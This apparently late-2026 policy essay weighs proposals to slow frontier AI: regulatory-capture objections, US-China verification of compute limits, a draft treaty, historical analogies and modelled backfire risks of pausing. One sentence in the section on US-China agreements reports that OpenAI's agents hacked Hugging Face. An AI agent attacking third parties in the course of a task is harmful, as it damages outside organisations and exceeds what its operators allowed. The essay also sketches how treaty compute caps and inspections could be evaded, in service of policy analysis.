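David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. This is a reasonable objection to tests and audits, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one. It is an even stronger objection to a broad antitrust exemption, which would let the leading companies make agreements among themselves.

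The argument is less convincing against the waiting period. If the rule applied only to models well beyond the best existing ones, it would restrain the leader while its rivals caught up. Amodei would also protect small firms by applying the law only to frontier companies, though a challenger would face the law's full burden just as it became a serious competitor.

Karpf, who thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, objects that companies shouldn't design their own regulation. He adds that officials could already do more to hold companies responsible for the harm they cause. Amodei's later proposals partly address this. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm. A company that only wanted protection wouldn't choose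 these terms. But Amodei is still proposing the starting point for the debate, and legislators need enough expertise of their own to reject parts of it.

Government control has its own dangers. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, the Trump administration restricted several advanced models under few clear rules. Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Since the government can already delay a release, the choice is partly between public rules and improvised decisions.

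Some people don't want a slowdown at all. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented from the September proposal. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), wants to open self-improvement to as many people as possible because he worries about one company gaining too much power. He says companies that want to slow down should stop using the top-ranked model for their own frontier research and give everyone else access to it.

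Under Howard's proposal, the frontier could still advance, though he claims it would stand still by definition. The second-placed company could use the top model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to that company. The proposal would spread power more widely without necessarily slowing AI development. But he is right that a pacing rule should not let the leader keep its best model for its own research while denying it to everyone else.

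*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Venkatesh Rao, 2026) argues that people who want fast progress should support pacing, because "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This could be true if going too fast caused an accident that led to a ban much longer than the delay from pacing. People who think such an accident is unlikely have little reason to accept that delay.

Others think pacing is far too weak. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The AI Safety Newsletter later reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the call, including five Nobel laureates. Lifland's group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, the group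 would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Leicht adds that it would be a blunder to halt progress and later resume in a worse position. But a full stop that required companies to turn off their research chips would be easier to verify than pacing, because inspectors would only have to check that the chips were off, rather than work out what millions of running chips were doing.

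## Could a slowdown hold between countries?

If only American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would eventually catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even a complete American stop might gain only about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A long slowdown would therefore need an agreement between the United States and China, and then a way to bring in other countries. Neither government would trust the other's promises, so each would need to be able to check that the other was complying.

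### Why agreements start with chips

The chips that train frontier models are much easier to control than ideas for better algorithms, which can cross a border in somebody's head. The chips are expensive and specialised, and a developer needs thousands of them. Very few companies can make them, and most of the advanced ones come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could therefore count most new chips at a handful of factories.

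Large data centres are also hard to hide. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much power the chips inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Other buildings of almost the same design had few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Water vapour over one tower and signs that fans were turning suggested the site was running.

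Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the working buildings had as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000. So outsiders can find a large site and tell whether it is running, but they can only roughly estimate its computing power. The images also don't show what the chips are used for.

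### What each check could detect

A chip register, which would record who owns each chip and where it is, could cover most of the world's computing capacity quite soon, even if it listed only new chips. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the register would cover about 70 percent of capacity after one year and 91 percent after two. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unregistered chips, because a secret project needs only enough for itself. They want police and intelligence agencies to track down older chips too, using sales records, power use and whistleblowers.

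Inspectors would then visit the sites to check what the chips are doing. Training a large model involves constant heavy traffic between thousands of chips, while a finished model can run on a small group of them. Inspectors could measure this traffic or limit the connections between groups. The method is becoming less reliable because much of a model's later training now consists of practising tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

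With on-chip reporting, the chip would keep a tamper-resistant record of its work, so inspectors could visit less often. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that remote methods like this were at an early stage. Owners might also get around them, for example by not installing the necessary software update. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still includes developing verification technology faster.

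A limit on the size of training runs gives inspectors something definite to enforce. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such limits as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. Some national laws already use them, but these laws rely mostly on self-reporting by companies.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Outside researchers already do it |
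| Chip register | Chips that have gone missing | Older and smuggled chips | No international register |
| Site inspection | Undeclared training at known sites | Secret sites | Feasible, but no treaty provides for it |
| On-chip reporting | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | The purpose of the work | Early development |
| Limit on training runs | Runs that are too large | Better algorithms | In some national laws, but in no treaty |

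### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council. Its main limits are:

- **More than 10²⁴ operations:** nobody may carry out a training run this large.
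- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** developers need approval, inspectors monitor the run, and only approved methods are allowed.
- **Less than 10²²:** developers need no approval.
- **More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent:** owners may keep this many chips together only at monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Under these limits, nobody could train a new model with as much computation as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, though people could keep using existing models.

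The 16-chip rule fits the other limits fairly well. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone trying to cheat could link a hundred such clusters over the internet. If the slow connections didn't limit them, the clusters could reach 10²⁴ in about a week, using chips worth $50 million.

The treaty would give much less protection against a country that broke it openly. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. If all of it could work efficiently on one training run, it would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 minutes and 10²⁷ in ten days. If a government expelled the inspectors, other countries might have only weeks to respond.

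Scher and colleagues accept that letting countries keep their AI chips shortens the warning time. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the AI they already use. The draft instead relies on enforcement, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions and ending with action to disrupt the violator's project. The threat of disruption might work against a small country, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so carrying it out against either would be dangerous and the threat would be hard to believe.

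Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The treaty would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and America's technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments might misuse the power to monitor researchers. But they argue that without a treaty, as few as one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They also say the political will for the full treaty doesn't exist yet, so they suggest starting with transparency and adding restrictions in stages.

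### How better algorithms erode a compute cap

Suppose the cap stays at 10²⁴ operations while algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. Developers could then build better models every year without breaking the cap.

| Years after the treaty starts | Operations that a run at the cap would be worth with the original algorithms | Cap needed to stop models improving | Unmonitored chips allowed if that limit shrinks too |
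|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0 |

To stop models from improving, governments would have to cut the cap on training operations by two thirds every year. One treaty proposal described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* has countries meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. If they failed to agree on cuts, after a little over four years developers could match the best model originally allowed using fewer than 10²² operations, and they wouldn't need permission. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

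A software-driven takeoff would erode the cap faster. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise ninefold a year, and the four years would shrink to about two. A single discovery could also use up much of that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

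But the cap would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers couldn't test their ideas in large training runs. Research mentioned earlier found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved only 1.5-fold a year in small runs. At that rate, closing the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds would take more than 11 years. So a fixed cap could fail within two years or hold for a decade, depending largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

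### Research that looks like ordinary use

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict training runs and also research on more capable general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence agencies to look for secret projects. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research.

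This plan has become harder to carry out since it was proposed. It was meant to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, so it let people keep running existing models. By late 2026, existing models were already doing a good deal of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. A country could respect every limit on training while running huge numbers of copies of a permitted model to look for better algorithms.

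These copies could run in the same buildings and on the same chips as the ones that serve customers, so satellite images would look the same either way. On-chip reporting might confirm that the chips were running a model rather than training one, but not what the model was working on. To find out, inspectors would have to read its work, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Interviews would also reveal less if a few people could direct most of the research.

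Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require "more invasive measures".

Chip limits would still be useful, especially if progress depended heavily on large experiments. If AI could keep improving mainly by reasoning more carefully about small experiments, inspectors would have to examine the research itself.

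### How much computing power each country has

The United States has far more computing power than China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

The Huawei site that Cottier and Bye studied is probably among the largest in China, but Colossus 2 has about 14 times its capacity. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together, they would match about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. China's total is larger because it also has older Huawei chips and some Nvidia ones, and its companies rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't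 know how China uses computing power unless something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme identifies the users.

Limited chip production will probably keep China behind for several years. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and its chips get less performance out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

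China is much further behind America in chips than in models, and its best open-weight model is only about three months behind. But in a software-driven takeoff, the number of chips would matter more, because it would determine how many AI researchers each country could run. Two countries with equally good models could then progress at very different speeds.

### What the two governments have agreed

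During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

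Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents hacked a Chinese firm, as OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Beijing might suspect a government attack. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, though Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe them.

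In public, Xi has been more cautious about AI than Trump. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

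Xi's statements don't show that China would accept a binding limit, because they commit it to nothing and the country that is behind has a reason to want the leader to slow down. American negotiators could learn more by asking whether China would let inspectors into its largest data centres, but the United States would have to offer the same access in return.

### Do chip controls buy time or prevent a deal?

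The United States restricts which AI chips China can buy. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. That week, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

The main safety argument for these controls is that a longer American lead leaves more time for caution. Noahpinion adds that a longer lead would strengthen America's position in negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, also wants tighter controls on them.

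The opposing argument is that controls make an agreement less likely. Analysts said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new restrictions would test a fragile improvement in relations. Chinese officials may conclude that any American proposal to limit AI is another attempt to keep China behind. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. The more chips it makes, the less a register could rely on factories in countries friendly to America. Smuggling also makes existing chips harder to count.

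Both arguments have some merit, but controls allow more time for safety work only if American companies slow down. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a reason to keep the lead rather than give up some of it to be more cautious. The third step of Amodei's plan is to keep the controls while seeking an agreement with China. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections. That offer would appeal less to China as Huawei's chips improved, and Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry. But if Epoch AI is right about Huawei's shortages, China should still want better American chips for at least the next two years.

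### What earlier agreements suggest

In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but that treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to measure the explosions.

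The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests is encouraging because bitter rivals accepted a number that each could check. A limit on AI training would be harder to check, because an underground explosion sends out shock waves that other countries can record, while a training run only makes a data centre busy. A training run of a fixed size also produces a better model every year, unlike a 150-kiloton bomb, whose strength stays the same. Even under the nuclear limit, both countries went on improving their weapons with the tests they could still carry out. AI could similarly keep improving under a treaty that capped training runs but left research alone.

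**The Asilomar moratorium.** In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

As in AI, the researchers themselves raised the alarm before any disaster. They also had a plan for ending the pause, which many proposals for an AI pause lack. But their pause lasted only about seven months, and very little commercial money was at stake. Most of the researchers also depended on public funding, so governments could withhold grants to enforce the rules that followed.

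**Human germline editing.** Most countries with rules on the subject forbid starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Scientists around the world condemned him, and others did not rush to copy him.

The case of the gene-edited babies shows that a rule can survive a violation if almost everyone still supports it. But editing babies' genes offers a government no military advantage and little profit, so countries had few reasons to race. The case also shows how easily a small team can break a rule without outsiders noticing, and algorithmic research poses the same problem. This violation harmed a few people, but a single secret project to build superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

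The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no system of inspections, so a well-verified AI treaty should be better at detecting violations that involve large training runs. Inspectors would have more trouble finding secret algorithmic research, because it can be hidden inside legitimate work, as the Soviet Union's biological weapons research was. Fourteen years passed between the treaty coming into force and 1989, when a Soviet scientist defected to Britain and revealed how large the weapons programme was. In a fast takeoff,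 other countries would have a year at most to discover a secret AI project.

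## Could slowing down make things worse?

A slowdown can fail because somebody evades it, and it could do harm even if everybody complies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is unused computing capacity that would allow a sudden jump once a restriction ends. If governments stopped AI research for two years but the stock of chips kept doubling every year, developers would have four times as many chips when the pause ended. If people also kept improving algorithms threefold a year, effective compute would jump 36-fold.

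| What keeps growing during the two-year pause | Jump in effective compute when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 36-fold |
| Algorithms only | 9-fold |
| Chips only | 4-fold |
| Neither | None |

Two ordinary years would have brought a 36-fold increase, so the jump would at most return AI to its old trend. The worry is that people would have much less time to adjust to each improvement.

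Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute. On that assumption, a two-year pause in which only the chip supply kept growing would shorten an 18-month takeoff to about ten months. People would gain two years before the takeoff but lose almost eight months of the period when AI was improving fastest.

The effect disappears if neither chips nor algorithms build up. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, accepts in *Mitigating pause failures* that leaving hardware research out of a pause could cause a fast takeoff. It would also pause research on relevant algorithms, but admits that this is harder to enforce.

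There is little historical evidence for overhangs. The forum post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* found only a partial case in land speed records, where the rapid catch-up didn't last. The American navy showed something similar between the world wars, but other great powers' navies didn't. This is somewhat reassuring, but a self-improving AI differs from ships and cars because it helps design its successors.

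Pausing only algorithm research could backfire in a different way, by making the takeoff faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that a takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability. If developers reach that level mostly by buying chips, many easy improvements to algorithms remain, and more chips are available to run AI researchers. Faster early spending should have a similar effect to a pause on algorithms, according to the post, and in its example raises the takeoff's top speed from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year.

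Most of that increase comes from the extra AI researchers. Without them, the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. Several inputs are arbitrary, and the effect vanishes if spending would have reached its maximum before the takeoff anyway. One commenter objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, when it has been doubling every couple of years.

### When a slower takeoff is more dangerous

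Gan's model compares the danger of going slowly with the danger of going fast. It starts from the 18-month takeoff and 75 percent chance of catastrophe in Gan's example of racing companies, and assumes that chips double every six months. Half of the danger comes from having powerful models in use, so it grows with time. The other half comes from each step to a stronger model, and taking a step faster or slower doesn't change its danger. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger.

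In this model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety, because developers wait with a fairly safe AI and then use their extra chips to get through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk because developers wait with a dangerous AI.

An overhang therefore helps in Gan's model, but only because Gan assumes that fast steps are no more dangerous than slow ones. That seems doubtful, since developers who move faster have less time to test each model. Gan acknowledges that a rapid catch-up could add risk if this assumption is wrong.

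In the model, slowing down could also backfire without an overhang. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. Making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the resulting delay comes late in the takeoff.

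Gan tried ten versions of the model, with different assumptions about safety research and about danger after the takeoff. A pause devoted to safety lowered the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 points. Limiting capability research while spending more on safety also lowered it in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. The effect of the rule about old models ranged from lowering the risk by 36 points to raising it by 12. When safety research achieved nothing, slowing down was still harmful even if the takeoff lasted twice as long.

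### Who keeps going

If only careful developers slow down, careless ones may build the most dangerous systems. This could happen even without cheating, because a rule requiring a slowdown may not cover every developer.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that is six months behind the leader, ignores the slowdown and learns about safety half as fast. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for different amounts of capability research by the leader. The leader uses 5 percent of its compute for safety in the first row and 25 percent in the others.

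| Leader's compute for capability research | Total risk | From the leader | From the rival | Total risk if neither country's success protects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 5% | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |

The first three risk columns are based on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes its takeoff. In that case, the leader can slow down too much, because the rival spends longer building dangerous systems before either one finishes. If both countries complete their takeoffs instead, the slowest option in the table is the safest. So whether a very slow leader makes things worse depends on what the first superhuman AI can do to protect everyone else.

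Slowing the leader also slows rivals that copy it. In the model, the rival initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader, so if the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

A rule that covers only one company doesn't restrict its domestic rivals, and even a rule for American companies doesn't restrict Chinese ones. A pause that binds both countries can last longer than 12 months, the point at which the rival would otherwise overtake. A two-year pause, with safety research continuing, would cut the total risk from 80 to 7 percent, or from 99 to 79 percent if each takeoff runs to completion.

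### Research in secret

Even a pause that covers every country could push research where outsiders can't see it. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move work from companies to the military, where it would have less oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

Growing chip stocks make secret work more dangerous. In the two-country model, a secret project that starts on the first day of a joint pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. The longer the pause lasts, the faster inspectors have to find violations, and faster detection costs more.

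In Gan's main example, both governments would be willing to pay for enough monitoring until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost month 32, while doubling it prevents an agreement. These dates depend on invented values for what each government could gain or lose. The shrinking warning time is a more reliable result because it appears in every variant that starts with any warning time. If chip stocks stopped growing, the warning time would stay at 12 months, so limiting chip production would help against both secrecy and an overhang.

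### When to spend a pause

Bostrom argues that a pause is most useful once developers have a system close to the dangerous one, because they can then study that system directly. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his examples, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for between a few months and a few years.

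Gan's one-country model gives less reason to delay a pause. In the model, a 12-month pause for safety research at the start of the takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Waiting helps slightly if safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff and half of what people learned at the start becomes useless by the end. In that case, the risk is 27 percent if the pause starts in month nine, the best time, and 30 percent if it starts immediately.

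Waiting too long to pause could do far more harm. Three quarters of the danger in the 18-month takeoff comes in its last three months. In the simplest version of the model, a pause for safety research does more harm than good if it begins after month 16.7. A developer that planned to pause in month 15 but recognised that point two months late would be too late for the pause to help.

Such a delay is quite likely, since Anthropic noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. Häggström's comparison with driving through fog applies here, because nobody knows exactly where the edge is.

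The model leaves out a political risk of pausing too soon. If nothing bad happens, people may decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another one. This is a good reason not to use all the available time at the start, but it doesn't justify waiting for certainty before pausing. A short pause for each new AI system avoids having to pick a single moment to pause.

### Delayed cures

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. People who are old or ill would lose the most. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down.

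Bostrom makes the strongest case for hurrying. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone immediately or raise this average to 1,400 years. Building it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster was below 97 percent. If success gave them an average of only 60 more years, the limit would be 33 percent.

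But these limits compare building superintelligence now with never building it, while a slowdown only delays it. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a delay can still be worthwhile. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in the next year. If the risk of disaster is 20 percent today, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers that risk below about 18 percent. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, the wait would easily be worthwhile.

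Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he left out the question of how to minimise existential risk, which would mean counting future generations too. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

A slowdown doesn't have to stop medical research. Scientists could keep using existing models, and clinical trials would take years in any case. But more advanced AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, and a delay would postpone that protection.

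### Who holds the brake

Enforcing a slowdown gives power to whoever does it. Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could make the future more totalitarian, and that a temporary ban could become permanent because officials might keep finding reasons to wait a little longer. A global ban would be especially hard to escape because development couldn't continue anywhere else.

He is less worried about a leading developer pausing while it is still ahead, because that pause needs no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. That limit also keeps the pause short, and a longer one requires giving somebody more power.

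Racing can concentrate power too, since the winner might control technology too powerful for anyone else to resist. And governments have restricted nuclear material for decades without creating a global police state. The intrusiveness of enforcement depends on what inspectors have to watch. A short pause might require access only to large data centres, while a very long one could require monitoring researchers and even home computers.

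Officials who can slow AI down could use that power to favour particular companies or keep the best models for themselves, which is a good argument for limiting it. A law could make each pause expire unless legislators renewed it, and specify in advance what evidence would end it.

### A longer takeoff or a later one

The table applies Gan's research equation to chips that double every year and a takeoff that would last 18 months without a slowdown.

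| Policy | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length | Time for the second half of the capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Now | Month 18 | 18 months | 3.5 months |
| Two-year pause, then full speed | Month 24 | Month 34 | 10 months | 2.2 months |
| Two-year pause, then the old pace | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months | 3.5 months |
| No pause, but research compute cut to about a sixth throughout | Now | Month 34 | 34 months | 5.7 months |

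If developers pause for two years and then go at full speed, the takeoff ends at the same time as it would with a steady cut in research compute. But the pause leaves people only about two months to deal with the second half of the capability gain, while the steady cut leaves them almost six months. To return to the old pace after the pause, developers would have to devote only a quarter of their usual share of chips to capability research.

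A slowdown lengthens the takeoff if it limits the pace while AI is improving and covers every developer that could take the lead. It only postpones the takeoff if it delays the start and then lets developers use all the resources that built up during the delay. Postponement can still be useful if people spend the time on safety research, better tests and inspection systems. A longer takeoff is safer only if what people learn in the extra months makes up for the added risk of living longer with dangerous models.
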